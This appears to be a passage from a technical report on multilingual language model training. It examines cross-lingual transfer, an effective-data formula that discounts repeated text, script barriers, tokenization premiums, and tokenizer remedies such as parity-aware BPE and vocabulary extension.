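The best mix contained no English for a model with 150 million parameters, but was 90 percent English for one with 1.43 billion. So the amount of text at which adding other languages stops helping seems to rise with model size.

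Jeha and colleagues think that adding English text keeps the model from memorising the repeated Arabic, which lowers the loss, and teaches it facts that 200 million tokens of Arabic don't contain, which mainly improves the test score. The test consists of school science questions machine-translated from English, so it probably favours knowledge found in English text. The gain might be smaller if the questions were about Arabic literature or local law.

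With further tuning, the researchers estimated that the largest gain was equivalent to having 13.4 times as much Arabic text, but this figure comes from a fitted line. In a direct comparison, the mixed model came within 0.6 percentage points of one trained on two billion tokens of Arabic alone, which suggests a figure closer to ten. The gains also took a lot of computation, as the largest mixed models had a budget of 97 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion for Arabic alone.

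In other experiments, too, gains were largest where the model was weakest. In *Learning from Child-Directed Speech in Two-Language Scenarios* (2026), models trained on only 2.5 million tokens got better at judging whether one sentence follows from another when the text was in both French and English, and French, the weaker language, improved most. *English is Not All You Need* reports that low-resource languages also benefit most when developers add languages in post-training.

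### A formula for borrowed text

The ATLAS formula of Longpre and colleagues combines a language's own text, the repetition of that text and the help from other languages in a single quantity, D_eff. It takes the place of the number of training tokens in the Chinchilla law and has three terms:

D_eff = S(D_t, U_t) + Σ τ_i × S(D_i, U_i) + τ_other × S(D_other, U_other)

In each pair, D is the number of tokens the model reads, including repeats, and U is the number of different tokens available. The first term is for the target language, t. The second adds the contributions of a few selected languages. Longpre and colleagues chose the three that most often appeared in the same training mixes as the target. Each selected language has its own weight, τ_i. If the weight is 0.1, ten tokens of that language count as much as one token of the target. The last term gives all remaining languages a single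 weight.

The function S reduces the value of repeated text:

S(D, U) = D, if D is at most U

S(D, U) = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ], if D is greater than U

The first pass through the text counts in full, and each later pass counts for less. A larger λ makes the value of later passes fall faster. S never exceeds U × (1 + 1/λ), however often the model rereads the text. Longpre and colleagues adapted this idea from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which introduced a scaling law for repeated text.

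Suppose a language has 100 million tokens, and the model reads them ten times. With an illustrative λ of 0.2,

S = 100 million × [1 + (1 − e^(−1.8)) / 0.2] ≈ 517 million

The model reads a billion tokens, but they count as only 517 million new ones, and more repetition cannot raise that figure above 600 million. With this λ, the average repeated token is worth half as much as a new one after about nine passes, within the range of four to ten that Chai and Xiong measured.

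The weights in the next table are also illustrative.

| Source | Tokens read | Assumed weight | Contribution to D_eff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own text, ten passes | 1 billion | 1 | 517 million |
| A related language, one pass | 2 billion | 0.1 | 200 million |
| All other languages, one pass | 50 billion | 0.002 | 100 million |
| Total | | | 817 million |

The 300 million tokens added by the other languages raise the total by 58 percent. If the language had ten billion tokens of its own and the model read them once, the same 300 million would raise the total by only 3 percent.

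The formula also shows why a large language has more to lose when the training budget is fixed. Its fresh text would have counted in full, but the text that replaces it counts for at most a tenth as much. In the example, the small language's tenth pass covers 100 million tokens but adds only 18 million to D_eff. From the thirteenth pass on, the model learns more about the small language from a fresh token in the related language than from a repeated token in the small language.

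Counting text in other languages makes the formula much more accurate. On training runs that Longpre and colleagues had set aside for testing, it explained 70 percent of the variation in loss when it counted only the target language's text, and 98 percent when it counted the other languages too.

However, S can only level off, so the formula can't represent runs in which repetition makes a model worse. Chai and Xiong fitted their own runs better by adding a separate penalty that grows with the number of repeats and the size of the model. Their typical error was 3 percent, compared with 13 percent for a formula in which repeated text only loses value. For a fixed text of a billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with two billion. Jeha and colleagues saw the same trend in their Arabic-only models, where the best number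 fell from 69 to seven. When trained on a small text alone, larger models therefore stop benefiting from repetition after fewer passes, which may be why adding English helped them most.

### Which languages help each other?

To choose companions, developers need to know which languages help which. Longpre and colleagues measured this with models of two billion parameters. They trained one model on 42 billion tokens of the target language and noted its loss. They then trained another on equal parts of the target and a second language, and counted how many tokens it needed in total to reach the same loss. The definition of their transfer score simplifies to

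score = 2 − (total tokens for the bilingual model / 42 billion)

A score of 0 means the bilingual model needed 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, so the second language neither helped nor hurt. The score is 0.5 if the model needed only 63 billion tokens and −0.5 if it needed 105 billion.

The average score was −0.23 for pairs of languages with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the bilingual model needed about 12 percent more text in the target language than the single-language model when the scripts matched, and 20 percent more when they didn't. So adding a second language typically hurt performance in the target language, and a shared script only reduced the harm. Belonging to the same language family also raised scores, but by less.

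Related languages with the same script often helped each other, such as Spanish and Portuguese, Swedish and Norwegian, or Indonesian and Malay. Across all pairs, though, how much one language helped another was almost unrelated to how much the other helped it (correlation −0.11). For 19 of 30 languages, English was among the five that helped most. Longpre and colleagues suggest that English, French and Spanish help so many languages because the web has so much varied text in them.

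He, Benhaim and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, argue for a simpler rule, that a language family's loss depends only on its share of the training mix. Languages from other families would then neither help nor hurt as long as that share stayed the same. In the comparison by Longpre and colleagues, this rule explained 67 percent of the variation in loss, far less than ATLAS did. It also doesn't fit the large gains Arabic got from English.

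### The case of Urdu and Pashto

Longpre and colleagues report that Urdu and Pashto had clearly negative scores with every other language they considered. These scores are only weak evidence that sharing a model hurts languages with little text.

The researchers measured scores directly only among ten languages with medium or large amounts of text. They estimated the rest from how a multilingual model's loss in each language changed after further training on a single language. These estimates agreed well with the measured scores (R² = 0.85), but that check couldn't include any language with as little text as Pashto.

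The test also doesn't resemble training with scarce text. It gives each language half of the mix and sets a target of 42 billion tokens, whereas a developer with little Pashto text would give it a small share and repeat it. MADLAD-400 has 770 million tokens of Swahili, so a Swahili-only model would have to repeat the text about 55 times to reach 42 billion. The score measures how much a companion language slows down a long training run, not how much it adds once a language's own text has run out. The tests by Chang and colleagues and by Jeha and colleagues come closer to measuring the latter. Scores were also higher for larger models and for shorter runs.

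Isolation can't explain the negative scores either. Urdu is closely related to Hindi, Pashto to Persian, and both use forms of the Arabic script.

### Does a different script block transfer?

Comparisons between pairs of languages can't fully separate script from other similarities, because languages that share a script often share grammar and borrowed words. Chang and colleagues found that grammatical similarity explained 24.2 percent of the variation in how well their models did with a million tokens. Adding geography and shared vocabulary raised this only to 26.4 percent.

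In *One Form to Transfer Them All*, Zhang, Jencks and colleagues (2026) trained models on eight languages in their usual scripts, and again with all the text converted to Latin letters. Hindi and Urdu are a good test because their speakers can understand each other but write in different scripts. The table shows how well the smallest models recognised what a user was asking for, on a scale from 0 to 100, after further training on that task.

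| Language | Usual script | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Urdu | 63.3 | 73.7 |
| Hindi | 71.1 | 75.7 |
| Russian | 73.1 | 77.8 |
| Tamil | 65.6 | 69.8 |
| English | 75.6 | 79.9 |

Urdu gained 10.4 points, more than twice as many as any other language in the table, which suggests that its script had kept it from benefiting fully from Hindi. But English gained 4.3 points although its text hadn't changed, so the conversion did more than remove a script barrier. It also reduced the training text from 50 billion to 33 billion tokens and freed vocabulary entries that had gone to other scripts. The gains didn't follow how much vocabulary the languages shared, so shared tokens can't be the whole explanation.

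More transfer between languages can also mean more interference. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) converted seven languages to Latin letters and found that both helpful and harmful influence between languages increased, with helpful influence increasing more. With only seven languages, the increase in harmful influence was not statistically significant.

Script also seems to matter in post-training. According to *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data* (2025), training on English, Spanish and French did not improve performance enough in Japanese, Chinese, Korean and Arabic, which seemed to need training examples in non-Latin scripts.

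### Are isolated languages left out?

Languages without close relatives or a widely used script still gain from sharing a model, but they gain less. In the tests with a million tokens, training alongside dissimilar languages gave two thirds of the benefit of training alongside similar ones. One benefit that Jeha and colleagues describe, less memorising of repeated text, may not depend on similarity. An isolated language should get that benefit, but the model should learn less about its words and grammar than it could with text from related languages.

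This is still an inference for the most isolated languages. Chang and colleagues' averages don't show how Basque, which has no known relatives, or Georgian, which has its own script, compared with other languages. Their study included no indigenous languages of Australia and few from the Americas. Each language also had its own tokenizer, an advantage that languages with rare scripts don't have in most commercial models.

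Transfer from a closely related language doesn't guarantee good results. Luxembourgish is closely related to German and uses the Latin script, but *Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) finds that transfer alone leaves substantial gaps. Transfer worked best when combined with good translations and other material made for Luxembourgish.

Sharing a model mainly hurts languages with plenty of text, when the model is small or when developers cut those languages' text to make room for others. Longpre and colleagues found that multilingual training took slightly more computation to reach the same quality in each of the six languages they compared, with the largest increase in English. Swahili was one of the six, but a language with so little text is usually limited by the amount of text, not by computation.

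Sharing a model could help or hurt languages with tens or hundreds of millions of tokens. It hurt languages with 100 million tokens in the models of Chang and colleagues, but helped Arabic, with 200 million, in models of 380 million parameters or more. Most commercial models are much larger than that, so these languages probably benefit from sharing too, provided the model is still trained on all of their text.

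## Do token premiums and shared capacity make each other worse?

No experiment has shown that a high token premium does more harm in a model shared by many languages than in a model for one language. The closest test, published in November 2026, found that a poor shared vocabulary barely changed how much a language lost by sharing a model. But it covered only two languages at a time, and all of them had plenty of text. There is better evidence that when developers add languages without enlarging the vocabulary, each language gets fewer entries and its text takes more tokens.

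### What compounding would look like

The two effects compound if together they raise a language's loss by more than the sum of what each causes alone. Testing this takes four models of the same size, all trained on the same text in that language. The losses in this table are invented:

| | Trained on one language | Trained on many languages |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary built for that language | 1.00 | 1.06 |
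| Shared vocabulary | 1.04 | 1.10 if the effects just add up |

If the last model had a loss of 1.15, the effects would compound, because the shared vocabulary would raise the loss by 0.09 in the multilingual model and by only 0.04 in the single-language one. If the loss were 1.07, the effects would partly cancel out.

Sharing a model among many languages could plausibly make the effects of token premiums worse or milder. When a word is split into fragments, the model has to combine them before it can use the word, and a model that covers many languages may have no capacity to spare for this. But many languages contain the same small fragments, so a shared model may also see more examples of them in training.

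Small interactions are hard to detect because random variation in all four models affects the result. If each model's loss varies by the same amount from one random start to another, the estimated interaction varies by twice that amount.

### Three models out of four

Longpre and colleagues trained three of the four kinds of model for English, French, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili. Some single-language models used a vocabulary built for their language. The other single-language models and the multilingual models used a shared vocabulary of 64,000 entries covering more than 400 languages. The researchers report that the shared vocabulary and the multilingual training each made training less efficient, especially for English.

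They describe these drawbacks only in words, but their fitted formulas allow a rough estimate. The table shows the losses the formulas give for a model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens. Hindi and Swahili are missing because the corpus has fewer than 20 billion tokens of either.

| Language | Own vocabulary, trained alone | Shared vocabulary, trained alone | Shared vocabulary, multilingual training |
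|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.28 |
| French | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.30 |
| Russian | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.41 |
| Chinese | 1.93 | 1.94 | 3.28 |

The vocabulary seems to do little harm, but the formulas are too imprecise to measure how much. Their exponents have only two decimal places, and rounding alone could change the English figures in the first two columns by 0.03 or 0.04.

The penalty from multilingual training seems far larger, but much of it probably comes from having less text in each language. The multilingual mix was 5 percent English and 1.42 percent each of French, Russian and Chinese. If the formulas count all the tokens in a training run, the multilingual model was trained on one billion tokens of English, compared with 20 billion for the single-language models.

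Even exact figures for these three models couldn't show whether the effects compound. The shared vocabulary raises the loss by 0.03 when a model is trained on English alone. To find how much it raises the loss in a multilingual model, we would need the loss of a multilingual model with a vocabulary built for English. If that loss were 1.25, the shared vocabulary would again add 0.03, and the effects would not interact. If it were 1.15, the shared vocabulary would add 0.13, and the effects would compound. If it were 1.28, the shared vocabulary would add nothing. The English row is consistent with all three values.

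### The missing model

Chang and colleagues trained models in which each language kept its own tokenizer when they added text in other languages. But their largest models had only about 45 million parameters, and they didn't repeat the experiment with a shared vocabulary.

In *To Each Language Its Tokenizer*, Signe, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) trained larger models of this kind, with 2.5 billion parameters, not counting those for the vocabulary. They used about 80 billion tokens of text in 21 European languages, 70 percent of it English. One model had a separate vocabulary of 24,000 entries for each language, while another had a single vocabulary of 384,000 entries that all the languages shared. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions each model got right.

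| Language | Shared vocabulary | Separate vocabularies |
|---|---|---|
| English | 52.9 | 52.6 |
| French | 39.5 | 40.3 |
| Bulgarian | 37.3 | 38.3 |
| Greek | 37.3 | 37.9 |
| Slovak | 38.1 | 38.9 |

Separate vocabularies made almost no difference to these scores, but the test provides little evidence about token premiums. A shared vocabulary that large already splits text about as efficiently as separate ones, so there was hardly any premium to remove. Signe and colleagues also trained no single-language models for comparison, so their results can't show how much sharing a model across languages hurts performance.

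In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) came closest to the full experiment. They trained 39 models with one billion parameters each, using text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. Each model learned either one of these languages or English and a partner language in equal parts. They built the tokenizers, each with 64,000 entries, from text in 419, 20, five or two languages. The fewer languages a tokenizer covered, the more entries each language got, and the better the models predicted text in the partner languages.

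They then compared each bilingual model with a single-language model that used the same tokenizer and was trained on the same number of tokens in that language, about 11 billion. The table shows how much higher the bilingual model's loss was, averaged over the four language pairs.

| Languages covered by the tokenizer | Extra loss in the partner language | Extra loss in English |
|---|---|---|
| 419 | 0.19% | 2.76% |
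| 20 | 0.69% | 3.08% |
| 5 | 0.68% | 2.43% |
| 2 | 0.65% | 2.29% |

If a poor vocabulary made crowding worse, the extra loss should be largest with the 419-language tokenizer. In the partner languages, that tokenizer gave the smallest extra loss. In English, its extra loss was about half a percentage point larger than with the two-language tokenizers, which is consistent with compounding. But the differences between tokenizers were not statistically significant in the partner languages (p = 0.42) or in English (p = 0.07).

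The tokenizer also didn't change which languages benefited from training with English. French gained, German was about neutral, and Arabic and Chinese lost. So poor tokenization probably doesn't explain why languages with different scripts help each other less.

This is good evidence against a large interaction in bilingual models, but it doesn't settle the question for commercial ones. Two languages compete for a model's capacity much less than 100 do. Von Rad and colleagues also trained only one model for each combination and used only languages with plenty of text. Nobody has run the experiment with dozens of languages, including some with very little text.

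*Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM* (2026) adds a little evidence from smaller models of English and Spanish. Retraining all the models with a single tokenizer, built from 100 million words of each language, barely changed their scores. But the original models had shown no interference between the two languages, so there was none for a poor tokenizer to make worse.

### Vocabulary uses up capacity too

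The experiments show little sign of compounding, but premiums and capacity are related. When more languages share a vocabulary of fixed size, their text usually takes more tokens. Signe and colleagues found that Greek takes 17 percent more tokens with a 128,000-entry vocabulary shared by 21 languages than with a 24,000-entry vocabulary of its own. Doubling the size of the shared vocabulary reduces the difference to 4 percent.

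But a larger vocabulary takes up more parameters, because the model stores a list of numbers for each entry. The smaller version of XLM-R, the 100-language model of Conneau and colleagues, stores 768 numbers for each of its 250,000 entries. These 192 million parameters are about 70 percent of the model's total. The vocabulary takes a smaller share in larger models. It accounts for 22 percent of the parameters in the 2.6-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, according to Signe and colleagues.

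Conneau and colleagues tested whether a larger vocabulary improves a model even when it leaves less capacity for the rest of the model. They enlarged the vocabulary of a 100-language model from 32,000 to 256,000 entries and made the rest of the model narrower to keep the total number of parameters the same. Average accuracy on XNLI, the test of whether one sentence follows from another, rose by 2.8 percent.

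Another comparison raised the vocabulary from 128,000 to 512,000 entries and kept the rest of the model the same. Accuracy rose by more than 3 percent, but the larger vocabulary also added almost 300 million parameters, so the gain may not come only from better tokenization.

These results show that vocabulary can be a bottleneck in a multilingual model. But every model in the comparison covered 100 languages, so the results don't show that vocabulary matters more in such models than in models with few languages. If a seven-language model had gained less from the same change, that would have been evidence of an interaction.

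Trott and Rivière (2026), in *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation*, looked for signs of limited vocabulary in existing models. They compared 20 single-language models of English or Spanish with four multilingual models on words with more than one meaning, such as "lamb", which is food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". People had rated how closely related the word's meanings were in 672 pairs of English sentences and 812 Spanish pairs. Trott and Rivière tested how well each model's internal representations of the word predicted these ratings.

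The multilingual models did worse, even after allowing for their size. Trott and Rivière then measured three possible reasons:

- how many tokens the model splits the word into
- how spread out its representations of different words are
- how much attention it pays to the word that settles the meaning, such as "marinated"

The multilingual models split words into more tokens in both languages, and their representations were less spread out. Their attention to the helpful word was also weaker, but only in Spanish. Together, these three measures accounted for the whole difference in performance between multilingual and single-language models. Splitting and attention each predicted performance much better than spread did.

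This fits the idea that a limited vocabulary is one way a multilingual model runs short of capacity. But the evidence is only a correlation, and it rests on four multilingual models whose training text also differed from that of the other models. Models that paid more attention to the helpful word did slightly worse, which is puzzling. The analysis added the three measures together, so we can't tell from it whether splitting a word does more harm in a multilingual model.

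Von Rad and colleagues checked at which of their models' 16 layers the representations of an English sentence and its German translation became similar. The match became close at layer 13 with the 419-language tokenizer and at layer 10 with the two-language tokenizer. One explanation is that the model with the 419-language tokenizer needs several extra layers to put fragments together, which leaves less capacity for everything else.

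They also tested whether two languages store a fact in the same place. They switched off the 100 internal units that mattered most for a fact in one language and measured the damage to the same fact in the other language. They then took the ratio of this damage to the damage from switching off the other language's own units, after subtracting the effect of switching off units for an unrelated fact. A ratio of 1 would mean that the damage is the same either way. The ratio was 0.34 for French and 0.10 for Arabic with the 419-language tokenizer, and rose to 0.56 for French and 0.33 for Arabic with the two-language tokenizers. It improved little for Chinese.

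Von Rad and colleagues suggest that better vocabularies might ease the curse of multilinguality, because storing a fact once for two languages should save capacity. In their models, the extra sharing didn't reduce the loss from bilingual training, but it might in a model with many more languages, where capacity is scarcer.

### The curse without a tokenizer

Crowding can hurt a model even if its languages don't compete for vocabulary. The models in *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* process text as images cut into small patches. Some scripts may still need more patches than others for the same content, but adding Greek to the training mix doesn't change how many patches an English sentence takes. The researchers also gave each language the same amount of text and the same number of passes in every multilingual model.

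The table shows how well the models sorted sentences by topic in the four languages they all shared, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Language | 4 languages, 86 million parameters | 16 languages, 86 million parameters | 16 languages, 307 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86.2 | 81.6 | 86.8 |
| Hindi | 84.0 | 79.5 | 83.1 |
| Ukrainian | 83.8 | 80.8 | 86.8 |
| Chinese | 82.9 | 81.8 | 82.1 |

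Scores in all four languages fell when the model covered 16 languages. The larger model more than made up for this on average, though Hindi and Chinese stayed slightly below their original scores. The researchers trained each model only once, so the difference of about one point in Chinese could be due to chance.

Using their formula, Longpre and colleagues also found that limited capacity increases loss as languages are added, even with tokenization held fixed. They used the same 64,000-entry vocabulary for every mix of 4 to 50 languages, so adding a language didn't change any other language's token count.

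So rising token premiums can't be the whole cause of the curse. A bad tokenizer could still make the curse worse, but neither experiment compared good and bad tokenizers to test this.

### When can the two effects be multiplied?

Multiplying the two effects can be roughly right for a language with a limited token budget, but it is wrong for one with limited text. For example, if a premium of 3 cuts the text a model trains on to a third, and sharing the model cuts the language's effective data by 20 percent, multiplying leaves the language with about 27 percent of the effective data it would otherwise have.

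Suppose the two languages from the earlier example of token budgets are now in a multilingual model. One has plenty of text but a budget of three billion tokens. The other has text equivalent to only 100 million English tokens, which the model reads six times. By the previous section's formula for repeated text, with λ again set to 0.2, those six passes are worth 416 million fresh tokens. Suppose also that transfer from other languages is worth another 150 million to each. The table counts everything in millions of English tokens with the same content.

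| | Limited token budget | Limited text |
|---|---|---|
| Own text, premium of 1 | 3,000 | 416 |
| Own text, premium of 3 | 1,000 | 416 |
| Transfer from other languages | 150 | 150 |
| Total, premium of 1 | 3,150 | 566 |
| Total, premium of 3 | 1,150 | 566 |

A premium of 3 reduces the effective data of the language with plenty of text by almost two thirds. Transfer offsets a little of this loss, because it adds 5 percent to the language's own text when the premium is 1 and 15 percent when it is 3. The language with little text loses no effective data, since the model still reads all of its text. Dividing its total by 3 would wrongly give 189 million tokens, a third of the correct figure.

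The calculation leaves out crowding and assumes that splitting words into smaller pieces doesn't itself change how much the model learns from a text. If crowding cut every total by 20 percent, the totals with a premium of 3 would be 920 and 453 million. But using the same 20 percent for both premiums assumes that the effects of the premium and crowding don't compound. Only the four-model experiment, run on models and languages like the ones in question, could justify that assumption.

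Multiplying the two effects is safest when the effect of sharing was measured with the same tokenizer, model size and amount of text. Combining figures from different studies can give badly wrong estimates. In Chang and colleagues' largest models, sharing harmed languages with a billion tokens as much as losing 63 percent of their text. Dividing the remaining 37 percent by a premium of 3 would leave 12 percent, which is probably too low. A model that reads only a third as much text in a language should lose less by sharing, because sharing hurts less when text is scarce. Even these models were tiny, and larger ones lose less.

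Increases in loss should be added, not multiplied, and even adding them assumes that the two effects don't interact. The formula of Longpre and colleagues for adding languages makes a similar assumption. In it, a premium that limits how much text the model reads raises only the part of the loss due to limited data, not the part due to limited capacity. The formula also makes the data part slightly smaller as languages are added, so the premium would raise the loss by about 9 percent less in a ten-language model than in a single-language one. The two effects would then partly cancel out. But Longpre and colleagues fitted the formula to models with one vocabulary, so this prediction comes from the form they chose, not from a test of different tokenizers.

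## Which remedies recover the lost ground?

Changing the tokenizer can make token counts nearly equal across languages, but so far it has improved models only slightly, or not measurably. A language with little text gains much more from starting with a model already trained on other languages. More text in the language helps with any tokenizer or model, and some of the other remedies work well only when there is enough text.

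### Giving each merge to the worst-off language

Ordinary byte-pair encoding (BPE) gives most of its merges to the languages with the most text. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2025) changes only how BPE chooses the next merge. At each step, it finds the language that needs the most tokens for a set of translated sentences, then merges the most frequent pair in that language's text. The merge applies to every language, so others that use the same string also benefit.

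The earlier sample of 13 English and three Swahili words shows the difference, with tokens per word used in place of the translated sentences. Split into single letters, English averages 3.5 tokens per word and Swahili 4, so the first merge goes to Swahili and produces *ma*. This lowers Swahili's average to 2.7, so the second merge goes to English and produces *th*. Swahili then has the higher average again, so the third merge goes to Swahili.

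| | English tokens per word | Swahili tokens per word | Tokens in the whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BPE | 1.3 | 4.0 | 29 |
| Parity-aware BPE | 2.5 | 2.0 | 39 |

Parity raises the token count sharply here because English loses tokens as common as *the*. In a vocabulary of 128,000 entries, the large languages probably lose only rare strings. Foroutan and colleagues compared tokenizers of that size on translated sentences in 30 languages, and the total number of tokens hardly changed with parity. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality between the languages (0 means equal counts), fell from 0.064 to 0.007. This means the average difference between two languages fell from about 13 percent of the mean count to about 1.4 percent.

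That 13 percent is small next to the premiums of 5 or 10 in some commercial tokenizers, partly because the researchers' sample already gave small languages more than their natural share. The test sentences are also split equally among languages, so a developer whose training text is mostly English and Russian could still see the total rise.

Foroutan and colleagues trained their language models with milder versions, in which ordinary BPE chooses the first half of the merges. These versions cut inequality by 70 to 77 percent in the 30-language comparison. The models had three billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, for six of the 22 languages tested.

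| Language | Ordinary BPE | Parity-aware BPE | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 43.0 | 44.2 | 35.5 |
| German | 32.9 | 34.8 | 30.6 |
| Telugu | 32.7 | 33.5 | 30.0 |
| Tamil | 31.3 | 32.3 | 31.3 |
| Bengali | 25.0 | 23.5 | 25.0 |
| Persian | 42.8 | 39.2 | 25.0 |

Accuracy rose in 14 languages and fell in six, nearly always within the margin of error. So parity-aware BPE made token counts fairer without measurably helping or harming accuracy. In Tamil and Bengali the models hardly beat guessing, so those results reveal little about the tokenizer's effect. The experiment also doesn't rule out harm to a language with very little text. Such a language can get more vocabulary than its text supports, as Tamil did in Meister and colleagues' experiments.

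The method needs text labelled by language, but only a small set of translated sentences. Where no translations exist, developers can set a target for each language instead. In the 30-language comparison, this approach reduced inequality by only 38 percent.

### Tokens longer than a word

Most tokenizers never let a token cross a space, which adds the most tokens in languages that use many short words. *SuperBPE* (2025) removes that limit. Ordinary BPE splits "By the way, I am a fan of the Milky Way" into 13 tokens, and SuperBPE into seven. Once a fixed expression has begun, its remaining words are almost certain, so an ordinary model makes several very easy predictions. The best SuperBPE model improved on ordinary BPE by an average of 4.0 percent.

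Arnett and colleagues built what they believe were the first tokenizers of this kind for languages other than English. These tokenizers needed fewer tokens and had smaller gaps between languages at every vocabulary size. The researchers estimate that also giving each language its own vocabulary size would narrow the gaps further.

They did not train any language models, however, and they raise two possible drawbacks. A model does less computation on a sentence with fewer tokens, which could make its predictions worse. Long tokens are also rarer, so 300 megabytes of text may be too little to choose them well. The second problem looks more serious for a low-resource language, because the model must learn each phrase from the few places where it occurs.

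### Adding vocabulary

Developers can also enlarge the vocabulary. Somide found that the average premium of 19 African languages fell from 3.27 with Meta's Llama 3.1 to 2.46 with Llama 4, whose vocabulary grew from 128,000 entries to about 200,000. Somide calls this the study's clearest evidence for larger vocabularies, but Meta also used ten times as much multilingual text, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. Cohere's multilingual model Aya Expanse has 255,000 entries and still has an average premium of 3.00.

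A new vocabulary normally requires a new model, because a model's internal numbers are tied to particular tokens. In *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, Churchill and Skiena avoid retraining by adding single characters that the vocabulary of Llama 3.2 1B lacked and calculating each one's numbers from the tokens that previously spelled it. Averaging those tokens' numbers worked best overall among the methods they tried.

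In Amharic, 79 percent of the tokens in the new encoding were newly added. Each replaced at least two old tokens, so the token count should have fallen by at least 44 percent. To see whether the model still understood the text, Churchill and Skiena compared its final internal state for each sentence before and after the change. On a scale where 1 means no change in direction, the similarity was 0.98 for Chinese in traditional characters, 0.87 for Hindi, 0.72 for Bengali and 0.62 for Amharic.

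These figures show that the change disturbs some languages much more than others, but they don't measure how much it lowers quality. Churchill and Skiena point out that even 0.999 would mean nothing if the model gave every sentence nearly the same state, and they didn't test the model on any task. They suggest using the new tokens only for reading, because when writing, the model divides its probability between the new character and the old pieces.

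The Indian company Gnani.AI did retrain its model after adding tokens. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) describe adapting NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has about 32 billion parameters, to eight Indian languages. They kept the tokenizer's existing entries and added 32,000 new ones by continuing its merges on Indian text. Each new entry started as the average of its pieces, the method that had also worked best for Churchill and Skiena. They first trained only the new entries, on about three billion tokens, 90 percent of them Indian, and then trained the whole model further.

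| Language | Tokens per word before | Tokens per word after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 2.05 | 1.66 | −19% |
| Tamil | 3.77 | 2.29 | −39% |
| Malayalam | 4.97 | 2.77 | −44% |
| Gujarati | 3.61 | 1.91 | −47% |
| Average of eight languages | 3.55 | 2.18 | −38.6% |

These savings apply only to the native scripts, so people who type their language in Latin letters benefit less. The same words in Latin letters take 1.84 times as many tokens on average, and 2.58 times as many for Tamil.

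The new tokens at first damaged the model's English. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from 79.0 to 71.5 percent. In one training run it fell to 34.0 percent, because the software was slowly shrinking numbers that should have stayed fixed. Raj and colleagues fixed the fault, and the finished model scored 5.2 points higher than the original in Indian languages and 1.7 points lower in English.

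The tokenizer's share of the 5.2-point gain is unknown, because the model also had extensive further training on Indian text and the main comparison includes no model with that training and the old vocabulary. Later training steps can also undo such gains for users. When the researchers rewarded the model for correct answers in other tasks, the share of Indian-language reading questions that it answered in English rose from 8.7 to 91.7 percent.

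### One entry for the same word in thirteen languages

A shared vocabulary usually has separate entries for words with the same meaning in different languages, so the model learns English "eat" and Hausa *ci* separately, even though it may have seen very little Hausa. *Parallel Tokenizers* (Al Kautsar and Koto, 2025) puts such words in the same entry.

They took the whole words in an English vocabulary of 30,522 entries and machine-translated them into 13 low-resource languages, including Hausa, Amharic and Javanese. They gave each translation the same number as the English word. They filled the remaining places with pieces from a tokenizer for that language, so on average 61 percent of a language's entries had counterparts in the others. The model also receives a further set of numbers identifying the language of the text, which matters for entries that share a number but mean unrelated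 things in different languages.

Average tokens per word fell from 1.89 with an ordinary shared tokenizer to 1.57, close to the 1.52 of single-language tokenizers. Al Kautsar and Koto then trained two models on the same Wikipedia text in all 13 languages, one with each kind of vocabulary, and tested them on sentiment, hate speech and emotion. The table gives their average scores out of 100 for different shares of the labelled training data.

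| Labelled data used | Ordinary shared tokenizer | Parallel tokenizers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30.3 | 31.5 |
| 10% | 50.8 | 51.6 |
| 50% | 59.2 | 60.5 |
| 100% | 62.2 | 63.2 |

This is the best evidence here that a tokenizer can improve a model in truly low-resource languages, but the gain is only about one point. With all the labelled data, the gain was statistically significant in the two emotion tests and negligible for sentiment and hate speech. Its cause is also uncertain. The new design gives each language a whole vocabulary as well as shared meanings, and either could have helped, as could the different learning rates used in the two models' initial training.

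Al Kautsar and Koto tested only models that classify or compare text, not models that generate it. The method needs a machine translation system for each language, and many of the languages with the least text have none.

### Models without a fixed tokenizer

Models that read single bytes, such as Google's ByT5, have no vocabulary to divide among languages. They still need more steps in some languages, because their token premium equals the byte premium. Arnett and colleagues, citing Petrov and colleagues, give that premium as 3.94 for Shan, compared with 15 for GPT-4's tokenizer.

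A byte model lowers the premium only because it takes more steps to read English. If GPT-4's tokenizer packs about 4.5 bytes into an English token, a byte model takes almost 18 steps to read the Shan equivalent of that token, more than the 15 tokens Shan already needs with GPT-4's tokenizer.

Byte models may still learn better from scarce text, since there are only 256 possible bytes and each one is common. *The Learning Dynamics of Subword Segmentation for Morphologically Diverse Languages* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which models that read characters or bytes did better on low-resource languages than models with ordinary tokens.

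Other designs group the bytes to save computation. The Byte Latent Transformer, which Limisiewicz and colleagues used, has a small helper model that chooses where each segment starts. It has matched BPE-based models at eight billion parameters, according to *Entropy-Driven Pre-Tokenization for Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025). MYTE instead uses a dictionary prepared in advance to replace long strings of bytes with short codes for meaningful parts of words.

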